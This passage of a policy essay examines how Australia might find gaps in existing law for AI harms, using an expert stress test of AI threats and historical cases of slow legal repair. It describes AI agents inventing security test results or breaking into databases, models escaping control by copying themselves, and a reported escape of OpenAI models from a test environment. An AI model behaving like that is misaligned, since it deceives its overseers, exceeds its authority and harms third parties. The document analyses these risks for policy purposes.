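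If the rule still falls short, the agency looks for a way to amend it. If no amendment would work, the government can consider a new law, which should be technology-neutral, bring more benefit than cost and differ as little as possible from laws overseas. The Commission calls AI-specific regulation a "last resort" and would allow it only for uses of AI where the government cannot adapt existing law enough and a technology-neutral law would be infeasible or inadequate.

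The agency may find that AI causes a harm that used to be too rare to regulate, or that an old rule's wording may not cover AI. It may also find that the rule applies but AI has made the harm much more common, or made it harder to establish who is liable. The remedy depends on the problem. For example, Parliament can clarify a definition, while a surge in fraud may call for more enforcement or higher penalties.

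The Commission's reviewer has a much smaller task than Bennett Moses's, because the review begins with a use of AI and the harm it might do rather than with lists of rules and new activities. But an agency that works this way can overlook a rule whose unstated assumption has failed, if nobody has yet connected AI with the harm. The second step also requires estimating the added risk, which is hardest while a technology is new.

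The Commission accepts that some products need rules of their own. In Australia, for instance, a vehicle model has to meet detailed design rules before anyone can import it. The Commission treats this as a case where the government judged that neutral law, such as a general duty to sell safe cars, would not reduce the danger enough. However, its recommendation does not define "adequately", so two agencies could follow the same steps and disagree about whether an AI system needs its own rules.

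### Can a technology-neutral law go out of date?

The Commission prefers neutral laws because it expects them to stay relevant as technology changes. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies whether an employer uses AI, a questionnaire or a hunch. If the law banned only discriminatory AI, it would not cover the questionnaire and might not cover whatever replaces AI. The Commission's model is an Australian Act of 2024 on deepfake sexual material, which made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The offence would still apply if someone used a new method to fake the images.

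Neutral wording therefore protects a law when a new tool would fall outside an old description, but it does not protect against every kind of ageing. Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but Dickinson concedes that home video recorders and then streaming undermined the attempt by causing unforeseen disputes. Even a rule that names no technology relies on facts about the world, as Bennett Moses's bouncing car showed.

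One such fact is that an injured person can usually find out what went wrong. If a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there and hits another vehicle, the duty to take reasonable care is the same as before. But the cause might be a programmer's choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between systems, and Dickinson accepts that the victim may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. He writes that even an investigation as detailed as the one into Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Arizona may not determine the cause.

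Courts can get around this by presuming carelessness when an accident of that type ordinarily happens only through carelessness, or by holding a manufacturer liable without proof of fault. In 2013, a judge let drivers continue suing Toyota over cars that had suddenly accelerated, although their expert could not identify the exact software fault. Dickinson takes these options as a sign that the general law is resilient. But each option changes what the victim has to prove, so a court or legislature must first notice that the usual requirement has become too hard to meet.

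How well a neutral law works also depends on how easy it is to do harm. Fraud is illegal however someone commits it, but the police may not be able to handle the number of frauds once AI makes them easier to commit. Like Easterbrook, the Commission would try better enforcement first, but it departs from his approach on deepfakes. Convincing fakes used to be difficult and expensive to make, and the Commission thinks that a gap opened when they became cheaper, which justified a new offence. It also says that the images had already spread widely online, so its model law came after the harm.

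A technology-neutral law must still place its duty on someone, and technology can change who that should be. The Commission notes that Australian reviews of consumer law and of medicines and medical devices law both found it unclear who counts as the "manufacturer" of an AI system. It also warns that automation may displace rules written for a worker or an operator. The deepfake offence applies to the person who shares an image. Britain's equivalent offence was also technology-neutral, but in the Grok case it did not apply to the company best placed to stop the harm.

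### Who has to prove the gap, and who waits

Dickinson places the burden of proof on whoever objects to a new technology. He argues that the law should allow an innovation until it "demonstrably causes harm", and then provide a remedy. Under his approach, people who cannot prove that someone wronged them recover nothing, and he suggests private insurance for such losses. Insurance can pay a hospital bill, but it does not prevent the injury. This limits how far his argument can apply to safety laws, many of which exist to prevent accidents that no payment would make up for.

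Under the Commission's procedure, agencies look for gaps in existing law, but the default still favours those who oppose AI-specific law. Until an agency finishes its review, nobody can show that existing law is inadequate, and the government does not legislate. The Commission calls gap analysis a "prerequisite" for AI-specific rules, and it would have the government complete any targeted reforms the reviews recommend before considering what harms remain. It wants new reviews to begin immediately and current ones to finish as soon as possible, but it sets no deadline. In the meantime, people at risk are protected only by existing law, which may have gaps.

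The Commission replies that gap analyses will themselves improve protection, and that applying existing laws properly is urgent. It also fears the cost of unnecessary rules. It cites research finding that the EU's data protection regulation halved the number of new apps entering the market, though it acknowledges that most of the economic evidence covers only the short term.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including requirements for testing and risk management. In its interim report of August 2025, the Commission recommended pausing them until the gap analyses were complete. Business groups generally agreed, while unions and child-safety organisations were among those who wanted dedicated legislation sooner.

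The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, supported the gap analyses and the last-resort rule in its submission *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It preferred amendments and targeted statutes to a comprehensive "AI Act". But it opposed pausing work on the guardrails, arguing that this work should continue as a priority because AI was changing too fast and the whole economy was adopting it. A year earlier, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), it had praised the government's proposals paper, which started from the premise that current law might not adequately remedy some of the harms from AI.

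These positions are hard to reconcile under the Commission's final wording, which lists the guardrails among the rules to leave until last. They are easier to reconcile if the Law Council was considering separately what form the law should take in the long run and whether to stop preparing safeguards while agencies look for gaps. A government can prefer neutral law and still decide not to wait for every review before preparing safeguards.

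In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney objected that the interim report required more proof of harm than of benefit. The report estimated that AI would add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years but gave no comparable figure for the harm. Davis, Sacher and Santow noted that Australians lost A$2.7 billion to scams in 2023 and more than A$2 billion in 2024, and suggested that AI might be adding about A$500 million a year to these losses. They also cited Robodebt, an automated welfare-debt scheme that was meant to save A$1.7 billion but led to A$2.4 billion in payouts.

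Neither example establishes a gap in the law. Scam losses fell between those two years while the use of AI grew, and fraud was illegal throughout. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that Robodebt did not use AI. The figures do show that waiting can be expensive and that a government could estimate the cost. Davis and colleagues asked the government to commission independent modelling of harm from AI. Basic records are often missing, even inside government. An audit cited by Davis and colleagues found that the Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in use and had not completed a data ethics assessment for 74% of them. An outsider who had to prove that such a system was causing harm would have little evidence to draw on.

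They proposed a quick gap analysis, limited to the areas of greatest risk, alongside work on the guardrails. They thought a review of all Australian law would be too big a task and that policymakers did not need one. The Commission answered in December 2025 that guardrails designed before the reviews were finished could not make clear how they would fit with other laws. By then the government had moved away from the guardrails and chosen to rely mainly on existing law. The Commission's objection has less force against the framework law that Davis and colleagues had in mind than against a rigid statute, because the framework's definitions and duties would apply by default and give way wherever Parliament had written something more specific.

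## The view that the worst gaps lie where no regulator is responsible

The Productivity Commission proposes that each regulator review the law in the field it knows. Its critics reply that some of the worst risks from AI fall outside every regulator's field, so the government would still not know about them after all the reviews were finished.

### How every regulator can be right and the country still exposed

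The argument concerns general-purpose AI models, which one company trains and many others build into their products. In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority oversees aircraft. Suppose a hospital device and an airline's maintenance software both use the same model, and the model can also teach an amateur to grow a dangerous virus. That ability has nothing to do with the device or the aircraft, so neither regulator has a reason to look for it. Both could truthfully report that their own laws are adequate, and a minister who read all the reports would find no gap.

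Even a regulator that noticed the danger might have no power over the company that could fix it. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term risks, makes this point in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). A business that buys access to a model cannot inspect how the developer built it. Sadler compares making that business responsible for the model's dangers to telling motorists to install their own airbags. A hospital regulator can give orders to hospitals, but the model's developer may be a software company overseas.

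The virus example also fits Surden's idea of a latent constraint. Using a biological weapon is a crime whatever tools the attacker had, but society has also relied for protection on few people knowing how to make one. If a model supplies that knowledge, the criminal law still applies after an attack, but that does little for the victims. To protect them, someone would have to act before the model's release. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the charity Good Ancestors on Australia's cyber security strategy, stated that no regulation required anyone to assess models for dangerous information or prohibited the release of a model that posed such risks.

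Timing matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and modify. Developers cannot recall these copies, so a regulator that waits for harm in its own sector will be too late to withdraw the model. Good Ancestors cites an experiment in which the original models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests, and with about 95% after researchers removed the safeguards.

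Other risks arise when AI agents belonging to different organisations deal with each other. The Australian government commissioned the research body Gradient Institute to study these risks. The resulting report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share and lists who could apply each control. The department says the study found some gaps where nobody can currently act. In its response to the Productivity Commission, Gradient Institute (2025) had accepted that the Commission's approach could work for traditional technologies, including some AI, but thought it failed for advanced AI, which is general-purpose and whose future abilities are uncertain.

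However, a law can still cover a risk that no regulator is responsible for. Many Australian laws apply in every industry. For example, the Australian Government's *AI and Australian law* lists the duty of company directors to act with care and diligence, which a director may breach by leaving an AI system insecure. The argument is strongest when it is limited to prevention, because nobody has the job of checking a general-purpose model before it causes harm, or the power to make its developer fix it.

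A government can create a regulator to fill such a gap. In the European Union, the AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It employs more than 125 people, and one of its units looks for risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. Australia had no such office in 2025. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that its prime minister announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026.

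### The Australian AI Legislation Stress Test

A legislation stress test checks whether existing law would be adequate in specified harmful scenarios. Good Ancestors published one on 19 August 2025, two weeks after the Productivity Commission recommended pausing the guardrails, and presented it as an answer to the government's call for a gap analysis. For the test, 64 experts assessed five threats.

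The first was unreliable agent actions, in which an AI agent pursues the right goal incompetently. For example, an agent told to check that a computer system is secure might invent the test results. The second was unauthorised agent actions, in which a competent agent pursues a goal its user did not intend or exceeds its authority, perhaps by breaking into confidential databases when asked for market research. The third was open-weight misuse, in which someone removes the safeguards from a published model for malicious purposes. The fourth was access to dangerous capabilities, which covers models that give people specialised knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon or launch an advanced cyberattack. The fifth was loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself or improving its own design.

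Sadler and colleagues borrowed their method from the UK's national risk assessment, which rates how likely a threat is and how much damage it would do so that officials can compare very different dangers. They used five levels of harm, defined by deaths or by economic cost in Australian dollars. "Limited" harm meant one to eight deaths or a cost below $20 million. "Moderate" harm meant 9 to 40 deaths or $20 million to $200 million, and "significant" harm meant 41 to 200 deaths or $200 million to $2 billion. "Severe" harm meant 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than 1,000 deaths or more than $20 billion.

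For each threat, the experts rated current government measures as inadequate, moderately adequate or adequate. They also estimated the chance that the threat would cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and judged how severe the harm could be if it happened. The table gives the results that Good Ancestors reported.

| Threat | Rated measures inadequate | Gave moderate or worse harm a chance of 55% or more | Expected significant or worse harm if it happened | Expected catastrophic harm if it happened |
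|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not stated |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The experts did not rate the most likely threats as the most severe. Most expected unreliable agents to cause at least moderate harm, but fewer than half thought the harm would reach the next level of severity. They thought loss of control was less likely but more severe. Their top priority for policy was access to dangerous capabilities, although they did not rank it first for either likelihood or catastrophic harm.

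The organisers' article in The Strategist, *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), gives central estimates of the chance of at least moderate harm: 40–50% for dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. These are the probabilities that a typical expert chose, whereas the 33% and 18% in the table are the shares of experts who chose a probability of 55% or more.

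The article also says that if harm from dangerous capabilities occurred, the experts expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. Their 40–50% probability is for moderate harm, which starts at nine deaths or $20 million (less than 1% of what Australians lost to scams in 2024), so it is not the chance of hundreds of deaths. An expert could think a damaging cyberattack fairly likely, but have a biological weapon in mind when judging how severe the harm could be.

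A more important discrepancy is that the press release from Australians for AI Safety says the experts found current "laws" inadequate, while the title of its own chart and the later submission refer to "government measures". "Measures" is the better reading, because the organisers use it wherever they present the actual ratings. It is also much broader. Government measures include police budgets, technical staff and vaccine stockpiles, and an expert could consider all of these inadequate without having an opinion on any law.

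### How far to trust the ratings

The organisers describe the 64 experts as coming from leading universities, law firms and AI labs, with expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They do not explain in their press release or submission how they chose these people, how many others declined, or how many of the 64 were lawyers who knew the relevant Australian statutes. People who already worry about advanced AI are probably more willing to spend time on a survey about it. If so, the percentages describe the views of a concerned group rather than expert opinion in general. Small differences between the percentages also mean little, because with 64 people the difference between 78% and 80% is about one person.

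Good Ancestors had also already taken a position on what the government should do. Before the federal election in May 2025, it coordinated a campaign whose open letter called for an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails, as *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes. The press release for the stress test concluded that such an Act was the best way to make developers assess their models. The organisers were open about their views, and those views don't make the ratings false. But the same people chose the threats, worded the questions and interpreted the results, so an independent repeat would be useful. They have offered their method and scenarios to regulators and security agencies, which makes a repeat possible.

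The experts gave all five threats similar ratings, and none of the five was a threat that the organisers expect existing regulators to handle. It is therefore hard to tell whether the experts had found particular gaps or were unhappy with AI policy as a whole. A repeat could include a threat such as faulty AI medical devices, which Sadler says nobody disputes the medicines regulator is best placed to deal with. If the same experts rated the measures for those devices as adequate, their low ratings for loss of control would be stronger evidence of a particular gap.

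The ratings also do not test the claim that no regulator is responsible, because measures can be inadequate with one regulator in charge, several or none. Ofcom, for example, was plainly responsible for social media when people complained that it was failing to protect children. Sadler's evidence that nobody is in charge of general-purpose AI is his account of what the regulators do, which would be just as strong without a survey.

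Other surveys support part of the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Dangerous capabilities were again among the likely sources of the most severe harm in the next five years. The experts did not rate Australia's defences against these risks. Concern about AI also does not imply support for a general AI law. In a survey of American national security experts reported by Cybersecurity Dive, only about a quarter favoured federal requirements across all sectors.

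### Measuring the country instead of the law

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) looks across sectors without asking anyone to rate the law. It starts from a weakness in AI companies' risk assessments, which test what a model can do even though the harm also depends on where people use it. For example, a model that helps hackers is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals run outdated software.

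The framework groups measurable facts about a country under three headings. Vulnerability is how exposed the country is before anything happens. For cyberattacks, the indicators might include its reliance on digital services, and for biological attacks, population density and the presence of terrorist groups. Coping capacity is what the country could do immediately afterwards. This depends on things like the number of cybersecurity professionals, how quickly organisations install security updates, and stocks of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less serious, such as security standards for critical infrastructure or the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

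Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They identified several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons, and better adherence to cybersecurity practices within government. They did not attempt an overall score in this first trial, and they found it difficult to judge whether Australia had enough resilience without a standard for how much is enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, which compare Australia with other countries but don't show whether it is safe. They found a useful index for health emergencies but none with enough detail for cybersecurity, and some of the data was out of date.

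This approach can reveal a missing protection before anyone decides which regulator is responsible for it. If nobody screens orders for synthetic DNA, the indicator shows that, but someone then has to find out whether no law requires screening, companies ignore the law, or an agency lacks inspectors. The framework also describes a country at one moment, so showing that a protection was weakening would take repeated assessments. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that later versions could track changes over time.

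### From a scenario to a gap in the law

Those who trust existing law can object that a scenario is only a story. Nobody has records of past losses of control from which to calculate a 10–20% chance, whereas an estimate for pandemics can draw on centuries of outbreaks. This weakens the comparison in The Strategist, where the organisers put the two in the same range of likelihood and consequence. But officials can learn from a scenario without trusting its probability. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes scenarios that the UK's Government Office for Science published in July 2026 for testing policy, ranging from slow progress to a take-off. If a scenario is possible, officials can ask who would have the power to intervene. The probability matters later, when they decide how much to spend on closing the gap.

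However, the choice of scenarios can decide the result. In a paper sponsored by Google, the law firm Ashurst also applied Australian law to hypothetical cases, which involved chatbots, smart home devices and recruitment tools. Greatest Good's *Navigating the legal landscape* reports the conclusion that technology-neutral laws, current and proposed, could address many of the risks. This is compatible with the stress test, because Ashurst chose everyday products that consumer, privacy and employment law were likely to cover, while Good Ancestors chose threats that it thought nobody was managing. Both organisations, or their sponsors, had an interest in the outcome.

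A more basic objection is that an expert's rating of a law is not a legal finding. The government's claim that the law is adequate has a similar problem. In its National AI Plan, quoted in ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, the government argues that existing frameworks "can apply" to AI. But a law can apply to an AI system and still place no useful duty on anyone. To determine whether the law is adequate, a lawyer has to apply the statutes to a scenario.

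In one scenario, an AI agent breaks into confidential databases while doing market research. Good Ancestors suggests that existing cybercrime offences may be hard to apply here, because the agent commits the act and no human has the guilty mind. A lawyer would first settle the facts the scenario leaves open, such as what the user asked for, what warnings the developer gave, and which country each of them is in. The lawyer would then turn to the wording of the offence, which determines whether ignoring those warnings is enough for guilt and whether the company that runs the agent is liable for its act.

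Criminal law may not matter much. *Agentic AI*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, advises that organisations will in many cases be liable for what their agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy or negligence law. So the lawyer has to ask whether the database's owner could sue, and whether the threat of a lawsuit would make companies take more care beforehand. If not, the lawyer has to look for duties that apply earlier, such as whether any law required the developer to test the agent, and whether an Australian regulator could enforce it against a foreign company. The lawyer should also consider whether a court might interpret an unhelpful definition broadly, as the British judges did with cloned embryos.

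Watching what companies do can't replace this reading. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions against inferring from this that European law requires such reports, because the reporting duty depends on how one reads a single definition. Another company might read it differently and not report a similar incident.

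The lawyer's task is simpler for dangerous capabilities. Good Ancestors stated that no regulation required anyone to assess a model for dangerous information or prohibited the release of a dangerous model. This statement specifies the missing duties and when they should apply, and a lawyer could refute it by finding one such regulation. It is better evidence of a gap than the fact that 84% of experts rated the government's measures inadequate, because a lawyer cannot check those ratings against the statutes without knowing what each expert meant.

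## How long has legal repair taken, and how much of the delay was ignorance?

Continuous monitoring for gaps in safety laws is worth paying for only if governments leave gaps open because they don't know about them. If officials already know and do nothing, finding more gaps won't get them fixed. Bennett Moses's procedure is meant to address ignorance, while Marchant's complaint is about institutions that are slow to act. History can help show which has caused more of the delay.

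### Four dates and two lags

Comparing the cases requires four dates for each. The first is when the technology came into wide use, which stands in for the day the law lost its effect because nobody records that day. The second is when someone in or close to government documented the gap in a bill, a judgment or an official report. The third is the date of the harm that drew public attention, and the fourth is the date of the binding repair.

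The detection lag is the time from a technology's wide use to documentation of the legal gap, and the repair lag is the time from documentation to repair. Neither calculation uses the date of the harm, but that date helps to explain what the harm contributed. If a gap was on record years before a disaster, the disaster gave legislators a reason to act but little information that wasn't already available.

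The documentation date needs the most care, because a written warning does not prove that the people with power read or believed it. An agency's own report is better evidence of official knowledge than one judge's dissent.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats spread along the Mississippi and its tributaries in the 1820s. An injured passenger could sue a careless owner, but no federal law dealt with boiler safety. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines, but the proposal failed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that members had virtually no information about engines or boilers, so ignorance was an obstacle at that point.

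After an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury funded a study by the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The researchers disproved a common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. They also found that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to the common theory that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler.

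A House committee proposed federal inspections in 1832, without success. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people by Langlois and colleagues' count, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety Act that year. The Act required boiler inspections twice a year but set no standard for them. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, and inspectors had no other income from the work.

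Within two years, a Senate committee had documented the failure. In its March 1840 report, submitted by Ruggles, the committee complained that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, and that they faced no penalty under the law. It wanted better-paid inspectors, a second safety valve that the engineer could not tamper with, and a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with pressurized water to see whether it holds.

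The committee understood the gap in the law better than the physics of boiler explosions. It warned that spray in an overheated boiler would turn instantly into steam, a claim very close to the theory the Franklin Institute had disproved. The Institute had printed only 500 separate copies of its findings. The mistake did not undermine the committee's remedy, a hydrostatic test, because such a test can reveal a weak boiler whatever makes it burst.

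Congress took another 12 years. Opponents of regulation, most of them Democrats, thought it violated property rights. Confusion about explosions also persisted until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. That figure looks high for boilers alone, because Langlois and colleagues' data imply 388 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined.

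The Act of August 1852 created a federal inspection service and required a yearly hydrostatic test and a safety valve in a locked case, much as the committee had recommended in 1840. Congress therefore had this advice before the new disasters. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that explosions killed about 1,440 people on the western rivers between 1841 and 1852. They also estimate that the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 was, on average, 63% lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

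### Medicines

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered adulterated drugs and false labels. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* notes that the 1906 law gave the government no power to review a product before it went on sale. An honest label protects a patient only if somebody knows what the ingredients do, but companies were now selling new chemical drugs that nobody had to test.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by the 1930s people widely recognised that the Act was obsolete but disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. A reform bill reached Congress in 1933. Officials campaigned for it with an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". *Part II*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration, records that the bill still languished for five years.

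In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing the mixture. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Ryan's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* reports that the most serious charge available against the company was mislabelling. Prosecutors could bring that charge only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

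President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The deaths sped up the bill's passage, and according to the FDA's history, the public outcry also reshaped its drug provisions. Reformers had known since at least 1933 that the old Act was weak, but Congress did not have the exact remedy before it for all five years, and it learned part of what it needed to know from the disaster.

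The next major reform followed a disaster that American law had largely kept out of the United States. The 1938 Act required evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and his reform bill was struggling in Congress when news broke that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Newspapers reported her refusal in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked.

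Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have stopped it. The 1962 law also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object in time, a change that was relevant to the danger Kelsey had faced. But most of the reform addressed problems that Kefauver had been investigating before the public heard of thalidomide. No new technology had made the 1938 Act ineffective, so there is no detection lag to measure in this case. It does show that a harm can lead to a law that closes a gap unrelated to that harm.

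### Wiretapping

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. In the eighteenth century, an official who wanted to search someone's private affairs generally had to enter a building or open a container. The telephone made that unnecessary. Federal agents tapped wires outside the offices of Roy Olmstead, who sold alcohol during Prohibition, and listened to his calls for months. On 4 June 1928 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the agents had not needed a warrant, as the National Constitution Center's *Olmstead case was a watershed for Supreme Court* recounts.

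Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had not physically invaded Olmstead's property. Justice Brandeis described this gap in the law in his dissent, so it was on record the day the Court confirmed it. Washington Examiner's *Barone's Guide to Government* summarizes him as arguing that technology the Amendment's framers had not anticipated now let the government invade a person's security just as it would by opening a letter.

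Congress seemed to close much of the gap in 1934. Section 605 of the Communications Act prohibited virtually all wiretapping except for national security, but Schwartz explains that the Justice Department read the section so narrowly that it had little effect. Federal and state officials and private individuals kept tapping telephones, and prosecutors brought few cases. The department was badly placed to enforce the ban because its own FBI agents tapped telephones. From 1934, then, the country had both a gap in its constitutional protection and a statute that officials barely enforced, and searching for gaps would not have fixed the lack of enforcement.

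Congress also had evidence. *The Eavesdroppers*, a study of wiretapping directed by the lawyer Samuel Dash, documented widespread abuse. Lawmakers entered parts of it into the record of every major hearing on communications privacy between 1959 and 1968, according to Post45. They disagreed about the remedy. Police officials wanted permission to use wiretaps as evidence, while the American Civil Liberties Union called for a stronger ban and argued that courts could not supervise wiretapping effectively, according to a statement of its position in the Congressional Record (1965). Albanese (1980) argues in *Wiretapping and the Crime Control Ideology* that the Justice Department manipulated public opinion in the 1960s to win support for legalised wiretapping.

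The Supreme Court broke the deadlock on 18 December 1967 (Iannacci, 2018), when it overruled *Olmstead* by seven votes to one in *Katz v. United States*, a case about a gambler whose calls from a public telephone booth the FBI had overheard. In *Katz* and *Berger v. New York*, decided earlier that year, the justices also set out what a valid wiretapping statute must contain, including a description of the conversations sought and a limit on how long officers could listen. Congress passed one six months after *Katz* (*Electronic Eavesdropping*). The 1968 Act prohibited unauthorised wiretapping but let police wiretap with a warrant, a power they had wanted for decades, which helps to explain why it passed.

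### Engineered crops

The US Department of Agriculture regulates many genetically engineered plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Its 1987 rule rests on laws meant to keep out plant pests, so developers need authorisation for a plant if they used a plant pest to make it. This trigger suited the methods of the time, when developers carried new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours, and switched the genes on with DNA from plant viruses.

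Other methods avoided the trigger. In the same year as the rule, researchers announced a "gene gun", which fires DNA into plant cells on tiny metal particles. Genome sequencing later identified suitable genetic switches in plants themselves, so developers could do without both the bacterium and the viruses, as *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass* (Ledford, 2011) explained.

The National Academies' *APHIS Regulatory Policy for Transgenic Organisms* had pointed out in 2002 that a plant made with a gene gun and no pest DNA might fall outside the rule. Developers of such plants had apparently always notified APHIS as a courtesy, so the gap had not mattered.

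Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, tested the limits of the rule with a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, using genetic material from thale cress, rice and corn. In September 2010 it asked APHIS to confirm that the rule did not apply to the grass, and APHIS agreed in July 2011 in *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011). The company told the regulator about the limits of the rule because it wanted written assurance. The gap was still small. A research manager at Bayer told Ledford that *Agrobacterium* remained the industry's preferred tool.

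APHIS therefore had the early warning that supporters of a standing watch hope for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what followed. In January 2004, APHIS announced that it might extend the rule to engineered plants that could become harmful weeds, using powers Congress had granted in 2000. The department's inspector general pressed it in 2005 to complete the change. APHIS published a proposal in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew it in 2015. In a second proposal, in January 2017, APHIS acknowledged that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" under the old trigger. That proposal drew only 203 comments, but APHIS withdrew it in November after objections that it would hinder innovation.

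In May 2020 APHIS finally adopted a new rule that regulated plants based on their new traits and how those traits work, regardless of the method the developer had used. But the rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and it left out the agency's powers over weeds. Farming and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 the court annulled the rule. The judge held that APHIS could leave out the weed powers but had to explain why it was no longer worried about the problems it had described in 2017, so the agency's own account of the gap in the law helped to defeat the new rule.

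The annulment restored the old trigger. USDA acknowledges in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) that the regulations "do not take clear notice" of advances since the late 1980s. Developers are using the old procedures again, and in November 2026 APHIS announced a petition to release an engineered corn from regulation (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

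Whether the delay has made anyone less safe is disputed. The department said in its 2026 notice that decades of experience have revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants. If that is right, Brownsword would call this mismatch harmless or even productive, and it mainly hurts developers who face different rules for similar plants. The groups that sued fear that engineered crops will cross-pollinate with their members' fields. The judge accepted that this risk was real enough for them to bring the case, but it comes from engineered crops in general, not just those that avoid the trigger.

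### How much of the delay was ignorance

The table adds the cloning case for comparison. It counts telephones as widely used by 1920, when about a third of American homes had one.

| Case | Technology in wide use | Gap documented | Harm that drew attention | Binding repair | Detection lag | Repair lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | By 1825 | 1832 | Explosions in 1830, 1838 and 1851–52 | 1852, after a weak Act in 1838 | About 7 years | 20 years |
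| Untested medicines | Uncertain, but the Act dated from 1906 | 1933 | Poisonings in 1937 | 1938 | At most 27 years | 5 years |
| Wiretapping | By 1920 | 1928 | No single event | 1967–68 | About 8 years | About 40 years |
| Engineered crops | After 2011 | 2002 | None tied to this gap | 2020, annulled in 2024 | None, as the warning came first | 18 years to the annulled rule, 24 so far without a lasting one |
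| Cloned embryos | 1997, when scientists announced the technique | 2001, in a ruling reversed on appeal | None | 2001 Act on reproductive cloning, 2002 appeal ruling on research | Over 4 years | 19 days to the Act, about 9 weeks to the appeal ruling |

For steamboats, wiretapping and crops, most of the delay came after somebody had documented the gap. Choosing different dates would not change this pattern much. For example, if the House's discussion in 1824 counts as documentation, the steamboat repair lag grows to 28 years. For cloning, most of the delay came before a judge found a gap, and Parliament then acted within weeks. The appeal courts later held that the Act had covered cloned embryos, so officials had overlooked a doubt about the law rather than a definite gap. The drug case is hard to classify, because officials knew the drug law was weak but the deaths helped to determine what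 replaced it.

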